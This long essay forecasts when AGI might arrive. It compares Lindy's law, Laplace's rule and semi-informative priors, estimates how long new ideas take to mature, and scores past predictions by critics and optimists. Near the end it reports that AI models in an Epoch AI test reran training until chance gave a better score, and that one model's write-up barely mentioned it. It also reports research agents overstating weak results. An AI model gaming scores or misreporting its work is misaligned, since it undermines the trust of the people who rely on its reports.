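A forecaster should separate three outcomes, because each leads to a different date.

Scaling might reach AGI. If it does, the date depends on how quickly AI becomes reliable at ordinary work, so METR's headline trend would put that date too early. Internal figures like OpenAI's are a better guide, and their growth rate matters more than their current level.

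Scaling might stall first. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best public model will reach about 270 hours in November 2027. A figure near 60 hours on comparable tasks would mean the trend had broken, even if every horizon is wrong by the same factor. The forecaster would then need to know why. An electricity shortage would delay the next step by years but would not show that the method was flawed. If larger training runs went ahead and achieved little, that would be a reason to think AGI needs a new idea.

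Scaling might also continue but produce a system that is very capable and still not general. Such a system could do months of programming or mathematics on its own but could not take over an ordinary office job. Claude Fable 5.2 already looks a little like this. It scores near the top on mathematics and coding, but Hong found that it met Epoch AI's employee standard on none of the tasks. The clearest sign of this outcome would be METR horizons of several hundred hours while 80% horizons on companies' own work stayed below an hour. AGI would then require a new idea, although researchers would have much better tools for finding it.

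This last outcome seems at least as likely as a stall before 2030, because the inputs can probably keep growing until then and there is still little evidence that progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work.

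## Estimating when a missing idea will arrive

If scaling stalls, or produces a very capable system that is still not general, AGI will require a new idea. In the May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander suggested a simple way to estimate how long that will take. He asks how large the idea has to be, then checks how long ago AI research last produced one that large. For an idea as large as the transformer, he gets a 25% chance within three years and a 50% chance within nine.

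### How large an idea

Alexander's landmarks include neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010, as well as the transformer, human feedback and extended reasoning. He places AI methods on an evolutionary tree, where the missing idea is larger the further back AGI would have to branch off from today's LLMs. If Yann LeCun is right, AGI needs an idea about as large as the transformer, while Gary Marcus's hybrid might need one as large as deep learning.

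Alexander doubts that AGI will have to branch off any earlier, because the brain is a generally intelligent neural network. Artificial networks resemble brains only loosely, so his argument supports some kind of neural network more strongly than it supports the current kind.

To convert the size of a missing idea into the time until it arrives, he applies Lindy's law to the wait for the next idea. Under this law, the median remaining wait equals the time already waited. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains the intuition with two geysers, one that last erupted 100,000 years ago and one that erupted ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect only the second to erupt in the next hour.

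| An idea as large as | Years since (in 2026) | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years 4 months | 16 years | 38% |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

Alexander's 25% and 50% figures for the transformer and deep learning are correct. He then remarks that three to five years is about as long as people who believe in LLMs expect AGI to take. This makes the doubters and believers look closer than they are, because he gives the missing idea only a 25% chance of arriving in that time, while the believers' figure is a typical estimate. By his own method, the doubters' typical wait is nine or sixteen years.

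### Where the formula comes from

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) recounts how the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott came up with the underlying idea while visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969. The Wall was eight years old, and Gott had no reason to think he was visiting at a special moment in its history. There was therefore a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life, in which case it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down twenty years later. Gott published the general argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

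The same reasoning gives a formula for the next AI landmark. Let *s* be the years since the last one and *T* the whole gap between the last one and the next:

1. If today is a random moment in the gap, the fraction that has already passed, *s*/*T*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.
2. The next landmark arrives within *t* more years only if *T* is at most *s* + *t*, which is the same as saying that *s*/*T* is at least *s*/(*s* + *t*).
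3. The chance of that is 1 − *s*/(*s* + *t*), so

Pr[arrival within *t* years] = *t* / (*s* + *t*)

With *s* = 9 and *t* = 3, this is 3/12, or 25%. The chance reaches 25% after a further wait a third as long as the wait so far, and 50% after a further wait just as long. The formula also gives a 10% chance that an idea as large as the transformer will take more than another 81 years.

In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) tested the rule on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his 1993 paper came out. Of the 312 cases settled by 2007, 295 fell within his 95% range for remaining time in office, or just under 95%. But the range runs from 1/39 of the time already served to 39 times as long, so wide that most outcomes would fall inside it. For the next idea as large as the transformer, the rule gives a range of 12 weeks to 351 years.

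Caves, a physicist, thinks the derivation of Gott's rule is wrong. Before anyone knows how old something is, it is equally likely to be at any point in its life. Once its age is known, the forecast should depend on how long such things usually last. Gott's rule considers only current age, so it gives a 50-year-old woman a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Caves (2008) concluded that the rule suits only things with "no identifiable time scales".

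Gott would not use his rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests are there to see it begin. A forecaster in 2018, a year after the transformer, was in a similar position. The formula would have given her a median wait of one more year for an idea of the same size, and only an 11% chance of still waiting in 2026. In 2009, just before deep learning arrived, it would have given only a 2% chance of an idea as large as the layered networks of 1967 within a year. These two years were chosen in hindsight because the formula does badly in them, but 2026 may not be a random moment either, since people are asking about the next landmark because of a boom that the last one started.

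Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, offers a sounder basis for the formula. He shows that the effect appears even if the chance of an event is the same every year, as long as nobody knows that chance. Each year without a landmark is evidence that landmarks are rare, so the expected wait grows. A forecaster who starts by treating every possible rate as equally plausible gets exactly *t*/(*s* + *t*). This replaces the assumption that she lives at a random moment with the assumption that she starts out knowing that little about the rate.

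### Three other methods

The oldest alternative is Laplace's rule of succession. After *S* successes in *N* trials, the chance of success on the next trial is

(*S* + 1) / (*N* + 2)

If each of the nine years without a new landmark counts as a failed trial, Laplace's rule gives a 1/11 chance of one in the tenth year. The chance within the next ten years is 50%, close to the Lindy figure of 53%. But the answer depends on how the forecaster divides up time. Treating the nine years as a single failed trial gives a 33% chance of success in the next nine, while yearly trials give 47%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, removed this arbitrary choice by treating time as continuous. For a wait like this one, their method gives the same formula as Lindy, and so a 50% chance in the next nine years.

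Davidson (2021) raised a more serious problem in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. Applied to AGI from the start of AI research in 1956, it implies a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years. The same high starting probability inflates the rule's estimate for AGI between 2020 and 2036, which is about 20%.

Davidson's semi-informative priors replace the 50% with a lower starting chance based on comparable cases. If the starting chance is 1 in *M* per year, and the forecaster updates on failures at the speed Davidson prefers, the chance of success within *t* years after *s* failed years is

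*t* / (*M* − 1 + *s* + *t*)

This is the Lindy formula with *M* − 1 extra years of waiting. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can match any human at virtually any cognitive task for no more than the human costs. He favoured a starting chance of about 1 in 300 for it. His evidence included eleven ambitious technologies that took a median of 75 years to develop, and a set of mathematical conjectures that each had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year. After also accounting for researchers and computing power, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, and found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

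Those figures were estimated in 2021, deliberately without considering how close AI seemed to be to AGI. The method can still be used for a single missing idea. Someone who thought in 2017 that the next idea as important as the transformer had even odds of arriving within nine years would set *M* at 10. If it had not arrived by 2026, she should give it a 36% chance of arriving within the next ten years.

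But the starting chance is hard to defend. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, calls it useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" that could have a sensible probability. Davidson calls his own arguments for the number fairly weak. Laplace's rule has the same problem, since it simply sets the starting chance at 50%.

The last method assumes a known, constant rate. If ideas as large as the transformer arrive at random about once every nine years, the average number in ten years is μ = 10/9, and the chance of getting exactly *n* of them follows the Poisson distribution:

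Pr[*n* ideas] = *e*^(−μ) μⁿ / *n*!

This gives a 33% chance of no idea, 37% of one and 20% of two. The 67% chance of at least one is higher than the Lindy figure because this forecaster does not doubt her rate after nine years without an idea. She would also put the chance of waiting more than 81 years at about 1 in 8,000, compared with 10% under Lindy's law. Her confidence is hard to justify, because the rate of one idea every nine years comes from a single gap that has not ended.

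### How many ideas are missing

Alexander's figures are for one idea, but AGI may need more than one, for example a better way to learn on the job and a new way to choose which problems are worth solving. The table gives the chance that research will produce at least the required number of transformer-sized ideas within ten years.

| Method | One idea | Two ideas | Three ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
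| Constant rate, one every nine years | 67% | 30% | 10% |
| Lindy's law (unknown rate) | 53% | 28% | 15% |
| Laplace's rule, yearly trials | 50% | 24% | 11% |
| Semi-informative prior, starting at 1 in 10 | 36% | 12% | 4% |

For one idea, the most optimistic method gives less than twice the chance that the most cautious one does. Going from one idea to three cuts the chance by a factor of between three and ten with any of the methods. So if one person thinks AGI needs one more idea and another thinks it needs three, that disagreement probably affects their forecasts more than a disagreement about Lindy's law.

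Lindy's law gives the best odds when three ideas are missing, but lower odds than the constant rate when only one is. Under Lindy's law the rate is unknown, so an early breakthrough would suggest that breakthroughs are common and that the others may follow soon.

All four rows assume that the missing ideas are found one after another. If three groups of researchers each pursued a different idea at the same time, and each had a constant chance of success with an average wait of nine years, the chance of having all three ideas within ten years would be 30% instead of 10%. One discovery could also supply several of the missing abilities, as in David Wood's thought experiment about seven of them.

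Usually nobody knows how many ideas are missing. Davidson compared models in which AGI needs several steps with his one-step model. Their estimates differed a lot for the first few decades of research but then came within a factor of two of each other, because the forecaster can't rule out that only one step remains. This result helps someone who has no idea how many steps there are, but not a critic who has named three separate things that current methods cannot do. That critic should use the last column.

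### Which landmarks to count

Sevilla and Erdil also show how to use several past dates instead of one. If a period of *T* years begins with a landmark and contains *S* of them, including the first, they recommend this formula for the chance of another within *t* years:

1 − (1 + *t*/*T*)^(−*S*)

With one landmark it is the same as the Lindy formula. With more, the answer depends heavily on the list.

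| Landmarks counted | Chance of another within 10 years |
|---|---|
| 2010, 2017 | 62% |
| 1967, 2010, 2017 | 37% |
| 1967, 1986, 2010, 2017 | 47% |
| 2010, 2017, 2022, 2024 | 86% |

Starting in 1967 instead of 2010 adds a 43-year gap and cuts the chance from 62% to 37%. The gap is that long partly because Alexander's list of landmarks leaves out backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust each parameter in a network, which became widely known in 1986. Adding it raises the chance to 47%. The last row includes human feedback and extended reasoning, so its estimate is for a smaller kind of idea, which might not be enough to reach AGI.

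One reason to start in 2010 is that the field has far more money and people than it had in the 1970s. But that choice also relies on hindsight, because a run of successes began then. A sceptic could use hindsight in the same way to start in 1967, when a period with few successes began. It is safer to calculate the estimate from both dates and treat the difference as part of the uncertainty.

People also judge the size of a landmark in hindsight. The paper that introduced the transformer was about machine translation, and its importance for general AI became clear only over the following years. Someone who thinks extended reasoning was as large an advance as the transformer should count from 2024, which reduces the median wait under Lindy's law from nine years to two.

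### More researchers and harder ideas

Researchers may have already found the easy ideas, in which case the next one will take longer. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. His own landmarks do not fit this well, since the gaps between the middle ones are 43 and 7 years. But he is right that the number of researchers matters, and a forecaster can account for it by measuring the wait in research work instead of years.

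Suppose the number of researchers doubles every five years, and Lindy's law applies to the amount of work they do instead of to calendar years. The next idea then has a 50% chance of arriving by the time researchers have done as much work after 2026 as they did between 2017 and 2026. That would take about four years instead of nine, and the chance would reach 25% after about a year and a half. For the median to return to nine years, the next idea would have to take roughly three and a half times as much work as the law implies.

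Davidson found an effect in the same direction for AGI. Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years raised his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%, and counting computing power raised it to 15%. But the growth of computing power will probably slow from around 2030, so an estimate based on it should not assume that the recent trend will continue indefinitely.

A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing Davidson's work, applies the idea to the people who ask when AGI will arrive. If the number of people interested in AI forecasts grows exponentially, half of all those who ever ask will do so in the last doubling period before AGI arrives, so a person asking today should expect it soon. Caves's objection also applies here, because the person asking knows the date. People could also have reached the same conclusion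 in any earlier year of rapid growth.

Alexander expects AI to help with the search, so he calls Lindy's law a useful upper bound on the wait. AI already does much of the programming, though it did poorly in Epoch AI's test of inventing training methods. More researchers and AI assistance are good reasons to shorten the estimate somewhat, but the wait could still exceed nine years, because the missing idea could be much harder to find than the transformer, or more than one idea could be missing.

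### An idea that already exists

The missing idea may already be in a published paper, among the alternatives that laboratories would try if LLMs stopped improving. JEPAs and networks that keep updating their weights are obvious candidates, and there are surely others in papers that few people have read. If one of these ideas is right, the remaining delay is the time it takes to make it work at scale.

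Most proposals fail, so a large stock of untried ones is only weak evidence that the right idea is among them. A forecaster can assign a separate probability to the idea already existing. If she puts that at 30%, and thinks that otherwise there is a 31% chance of the idea arriving within ten years, her probability that it will exist by then is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.31, or about 52%.

This possibility is also a problem for the constant-rate model. If laboratories are putting off work on alternatives while scaling works, they may be searching more slowly now than they would after a stall. The lack of a major new idea since 2017 might then reflect where companies put their money more than how hard new ideas are to find.

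### Any large idea or the right one

Critics can accept all of this and still object that Alexander estimates when AI research will produce *some* idea as important as the transformer, while AGI requires a particular one. Researchers could discover a new way to generate video that is as important to the field as the transformer and be no closer to a system that learns on the job.

Some team wins the World Series almost every year, but that rate was a poor guide to when the Chicago White Sox would win. In 1996, they had not won since 1917. Caves points out that Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance at that point of winning by 2005, the year they did win. Assuming that every major-league team had an equal chance each year gave them 26%.

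Davidson likewise used the historical rate of technologies that transform society only to set a maximum for the probability that AGI arrives in a given year. AGI must be less likely to arrive that year than a transformative technology of some kind.

A forecaster can adjust for this by estimating what share of large ideas would be the right one. With one large idea every nine years, on the constant-rate model:

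| Share of large ideas that would do | Chance of the right one within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| All | 67% | 6 years |
| One in two | 43% | 12 years |
| One in three | 31% | 19 years |
| One in ten | 11% | 62 years |

Nobody can look this share up. It is probably higher than it would be if ideas arrived at random, because researchers know about gaps such as continual learning and are working on them. There might also be several ideas that could each close the same gap. On the other hand, researchers have known about some of AI's weaknesses for decades without fixing them, and the transformer came from people trying to improve translation.

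This objection is stronger than any dispute over the formula, and it can raise the median from six years to sixty. But it also needs supporting arguments. A critic may accept the rate of one large idea every nine years and think that AGI needs only one. To put the chance of finding it within ten years below 10%, that critic must believe that fewer than about one in ten such ideas would be enough.

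## Estimating how long a new idea takes to become a working system

Turning the missing idea into AGI would take time even after it was found. Someone would first have to show that the new method worked on a small problem. Developers would then have to scale it up, fix what broke and learn what it was good for. For three well-known ideas in AI, this process took from about three years to more than forty.

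### Three delays taken apart

Backpropagation had the longest delay. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying mathematics in 1970, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known as a way to train neural networks in 1986. Most of the field wasn't convinced until 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

Banks were already reading cheques with Yann LeCun's networks in the 1990s, so lack of a use did not cause the delay. The method needed some work. AlexNet, for example, relied on dropout, a new technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it cannot simply memorise its examples. But most of the wait was probably for data and computing power. ImageNet, with its millions of labelled photographs, appeared in 2009. Graphics cards became easy to program for general calculations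 only in about 2007, and AlexNet trained on two of them for less than a week.

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of those five years to scaling up, but the dates only partly support this. OpenAI took a year to go from the transformer to GPT-1 and another two to reach GPT-3, which had about 1,500 times as many parameters. Outside programmers had access to GPT-3 for more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI spent much of that time learning to train models with human feedback and finding out that people wanted to chat with them.

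Training language models to reason went from a published idea to a working system in less than three years. In March 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google described training a language model on its own explanations, using only the ones that had led to correct answers. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar abilities for free.

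| | Backpropagation to AlexNet | Transformer to ChatGPT | Reasoning training to general use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole delay | 26 years from 1986, 42 from 1970 | 5 years 5 months | 2 years 10 months |
| Finding the recipe | A few years, near the end | About 1 year | About 2½ years |
| Building computing power and data | Most of the delay | About 2 years | Very little |
| Finding a use | Very little | About 2½ years, including human feedback | A few months |

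The divisions are rough because developers often did two of these things at once. The table also includes only ideas that succeeded, which excludes any that people are still struggling with after thirty years, so the true delays are probably longer than these three cases suggest.

### What existing data centres would shorten

The wait for computing power would shrink most. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most 2026 Claude models needed, uses about 200 million times as many. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that if someone invented a new method in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

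Finding a use should also be quicker, because developers could put the new model in the chat and coding tools people already use. Data centres help least with finding the recipe, because they let researchers test more variations but somebody still has to think of the right one.

Alexander expects that if LLMs stall, progress will resume after only a few months of trying out existing proposals, from where LLMs stopped and at the same speed. He therefore recommends that even people who think LLMs will fall short extrapolate the LLM trend.

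The transformer is a good precedent for such a smooth handover. In the paper that introduced it, it beat the best translation systems after three and a half days of training on eight graphics cards. But it was similar to the networks it replaced. It learned by backpropagation from the same translated sentences, and it suited the chips better. JEPAs, LeCun's alternative to LLMs, differ more from LLMs than the transformer did from its predecessors. Nobody seems to have shown that a JEPA can reason as LLMs do, so a laboratory that switched to them after a stall would start well behind. A few months seems plausible for an addition to LLMs but too short for a replacement.

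### Could an obscure method advance quickly?

Steven Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace LLMs, and he thinks it could arrive with little warning. In his view, AGI will work more like a brain, which needs much less computing power than today's LLMs, so existing data centres would be more than large enough for it.

Byrnes measures the delay from two starting points. The time from the first little-read paper to AGI will probably be long, because many research groups have been publishing such papers for years or decades. The time from the last little-read paper, after which the results are too impressive to ignore, could be two years or less. He points out that LLMs were the subject of only a paper or two in 2018, and that seven years later companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them and they were passing doctoral exams. His starting estimate is roughly even odds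 that a new method could go from obscurity to AGI within seven years.

Bouchard, who gave AGI by 2032 essentially no chance, replied that LLMs had improved a great deal in seven years but had not reached AGI. They still have not after eight and a half. Byrnes can answer that LLMs lack whatever his method would supply, and that their development was delayed until enough computing power existed, as it now does. LeCun is more cautious about his own plan, saying in 2024 that it would take at least a decade and probably much more, or at least twelve years from its publication in 2022.

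Critics also doubt that today's equipment would suit a new method. Developers have tuned their chips and software for networks that mostly multiply large grids of numbers. A different kind of method that ran at a tenth of the efficiency would need ten times as many chips for the same work. At the growth rate that Mantell and Stewart report for new AI computing capacity, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years, or longer if growth slows around 2030.

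Software for running programs on thousands of machines would carry over to almost any new AI method. Bouchard accepts this but doubts that packages written specifically for deep learning would carry over too. Byrnes notes that people already use one of these packages, JAX, for calculations unrelated to deep learning, and that deep learning benefited from cloud-computing tools built for other purposes. Bouchard's objection is therefore weak if the new method is another kind of neural network, and stronger if it is something like Gary Marcus's hybrids.

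Money may be harder to find. Richard Sutton has said that fundamental AI research struggles to get funding. LeCun's company did raise a billion dollars before it had a product, but his Turing Award probably helped. An unknown researcher could wait years for enough chips to show that an unfashionable idea works. That wait would mainly lengthen the period when the idea is obscure, because investors would probably compete to fund the work once the results were impressive.

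Even a well-funded method usually works badly at first. GPT-1, for example, could not hold a conversation. The first system that learned on the job would probably learn some wrong lessons and forget useful ones, then improve over several versions. Its usefulness might rise more suddenly than its quality, since an employer has to keep paying people to check its work until it is reliable enough to work unchecked.

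### Can AI do the development?

Much of developing a method is engineering, which AI already does well. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, given a fairly vague prompt, had carried out the later training stages of Luna, a smaller OpenAI model.

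Research also requires people to decide what to try and to notice when it is not working. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

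The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

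Kirgis and colleagues tested only two papers. The graders knew they were reading AI-written work and might have preferred their own approach, but the problems were plain enough that this probably didn't decide the outcome. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers also failed in nearly all the same ways.

Epoch AI's October 2026 test more closely resembled the search for a missing idea. Owen reports that Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on a graphics chip, without internet access, to invent a better way of training a model. It compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training slower, and the figure fell to 15% for equal training time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

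Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5's working described these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them. Researchers would therefore have to check everything such a system reported, which would use up some of the time it saved.

A follow-up test is more relevant to the delay between finding an idea and making it work. Two newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra reconstructed part of it and got the highest score among the models, though still below that of the original method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several experiments went badly. So the models had trouble making a known idea work, as well as inventing a new one.

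Prime Intellect, an AI company, found the same lack of invention in its own test of autonomous research, where the best runs combined ingredients similar to those in published work. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that in its own research Claude can handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. That would help a great deal after the missing idea had arrived, but much less before then. These results may soon be out of date. Owen notes that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

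### Why faster researchers may still have to wait

Thane Ruthenis argues that even if AI becomes a good researcher, progress might not speed up much, because the only way to find out whether a training method works is usually to train something with it. That takes chips, and so does running the AI researchers. Ruthenis adds that most progress comes from picking the right trick and applying it to a large model, so ten times as many small experiments would not give ten times the progress. Greenblatt replies that good engineers also make each experiment use less compute and run faster.

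A simple model includes both labour and computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version by Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

Here *L* is the amount of research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for research. Ten times the labour with the same computing power makes progress about 3.5 times faster, and ten times as much of both makes it ten times faster.

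The model matters for interpreting METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up much more than that:

1. Models improve because of better software and because of larger training runs. Suppose the two used to contribute equally. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, since (3 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 2.
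2. Better software requires both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the number of chips stays the same, tripling the speed takes 3², or nine, times the labour.

Cotra gives four to nine times for the start of the acceleration and perhaps ten times now, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

The evidence for the doubling is less solid than the arithmetic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli thinks the share is below half, because Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more computing power for research as its researchers got faster.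 METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders cannot tell how well METR tested this.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) nevertheless moved their dates earlier. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before METR's report, even the most optimistic of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. If they are right, finding a missing idea and developing it could both take much less time. But METR measured how fast Anthropic improves the kind of model it already has, mostly on tasks with clear answers. A company could double that speed without getting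 any better at finding a replacement for that kind of model.

As an invented example, developing a new method might take 36 months: 12 of engineering, 12 of working out what to try, and 12 of waiting for large training runs. If AI makes only the engineering ten times faster, the total falls to about 25 months. If it also makes working out what to try ten times faster, the total falls to about 14 months. However good the AI gets, the total cannot go below 12 months without more chips or fewer large runs. This limit would matter least for a method whose merits show up in small experiments, and Byrnes expects the missing idea to be of that kind. Many of the most useful abilities of LLMs, by contrast, appeared only in large models.

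### One to ten years

A reasonable 80% range for the delay is one to ten years, with a median of about three. The delay starts when somebody has shown that the missing idea works on a small scale, and ends when a laboratory has a system that makes full use of it. The median comes from the two recent cases. The transformer's delay would have been about three and a half years without the two years of building up to GPT-3, and reasoning training took a little under three. This estimate could be too high because AI helps with engineering, or too low because both cases are successes chosen in hindsight.

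One year is realistic if the idea adds to LLMs, suits existing chips and arrives when laboratories are desperate for something new. To finish much sooner, laboratories would have to find a good recipe within their first few large training runs, and Epoch AI's follow-up test gives little reason to expect that AI can find one for them yet.

Ten years is a realistic estimate if the idea replaces deep learning or keeps failing as developers scale it up. LeCun expects his own plan to take at least that long, and LLMs have already been in development for more than eight years. The idea is unlikely to take 26 years, as backpropagation did, because researchers spent most of that time waiting for computers and data that now exist. It could still take that long if it needs data that nobody has collected, such as years of experience from millions of robots.

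## Checking doubts and promises against past predictions

Any estimate of how long a missing idea will take to arrive and mature depends on judgement, which forecasters may borrow from famous critics or optimists. Both camps have made public predictions for at least a decade, so a forecaster can check how they turned out. A fair comparison holds both camps to the same standard, counting only predictions that have a date, describe something specific and have a result that an outsider can check.

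Even this rule is slightly unfair to doubters when deadlines are distant. Someone who says AI will still lack an ability in 2041 can be proved wrong at any time but can't be proved right until 2041, while someone who promises the ability by 2041 can be proved right at any time but not wrong until then. Predictions whose deadlines have passed therefore give the fairest comparison.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
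|---|---|---|---|
| Kai-Fu Lee, 2021 | AI will still struggle with creativity, empathy and dexterity | 2041 | Largely wrong on creativity, mixed on empathy, holding on dexterity |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | Text will never teach an LLM that an object moves with the table it sits on | None | Wrong |
| Gary Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | None | Too vague to score |
| Yann LeCun, January 2025 | Nobody sensible will build AI systems around LLMs | January 2030 | Open |
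| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021, or 2026 at most | Wrong in general, right for some scans |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong, though Anthropic later came close |

### The doubts

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus made a more cautious claim than the title suggests, writing that the scaling of deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". His evidence was that models larger than GPT-3 had started to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with GPT-3's 44%. A reader of the essay would not have expected that gain, though human feedback may have contributed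 to it.

In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That is a different claim. Only the arrival of AGI could have disproved it, so forecasters can learn very little from the fact that nothing has contradicted it so far.

Marcus made a much better prediction a few months after the essay, when he offered Musk a $100,000 bet. The bet is stronger evidence than the essay because he could easily lose it. He listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029: explain what is going on in a film, do the same for a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. He would lose if AI managed three. AI looks close to managing the mathematics, since it produced several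 long computer-checked proofs in 2026, but the cooking still looks too hard for now.

On a podcast in 2022, LeCun said that no text explains that pushing a table also moves an object on it, and predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. OpenAI's models were answering questions about this correctly within little more than a year. LeCun could reply that they had only picked up a pattern in words, but he had claimed that there was no such text to learn from. LLMs' trouble with dishwashers suggests that his broader doubt about physical skill has held up better.

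In Davos in January 2025, Yann LeCun set a clear deadline, saying that within five years nobody in their right mind would use LLMs as the central component of an AI system. Nearly two years later, LLMs are more central to AI systems than they were then, even in robotics. But three years remain, and a successful JEPA could still prove him right.

Lee, a technology investor who once ran Google's business in China, set the longest deadline. Lee and Chen (2021) predicted that AI would probably still struggle to master creativity, empathy and dexterity in 2041. They included strategic planning, common sense and thinking across domains under creativity. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture connected two distant areas of mathematics, and the best models now match people on a test of common sense. The prediction about creativity has therefore mostly failed, fifteen years before its deadline,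 although AI is still weak at choosing worthwhile goals.

Lee and Chen wrote that AI could not make another person feel understood and cared for. John Ayers and colleagues (2023) had health professionals compare ChatGPT's and doctors' written answers to 195 patient questions from an online forum. The professionals rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, and under 5% of the doctors'. Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human ones did, but that people felt less heard when they learned that an AI had written them. This second finding partly supports Lee and Chen, who also expected people to be uncomfortable receiving care from machines. According to Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026), Lee now thinks AI will have the upper hand in every field that involves data,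 but he still emphasises human connection and thinks human value will lie increasingly in intuition, emotional connection and dealing with people.

### The promises

Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that he gave ten years as the upper limit. Hinton also said people should stop training radiologists. The number of radiologists working in the United States has since grown by about 10%, and the country has a shortage of them.

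The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about diagnosis from his advice about training. The advice was bad even if the prediction was reasonable, because diagnosis takes only about a third of a radiologist's time. American public insurance also pays for a scan only if a doctor does the final reading, so employment would have stayed high for some time even with perfect software. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis.

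He was partly right about image analysis itself. Knowable Magazine reports that AI interprets some images as well as trained radiologists, and sometimes better. In a large Swedish trial, AI-supported breast screening found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. But radiologists still took part in the trial's screening, and most AI programs that read medical images look for one condition in one kind of image.

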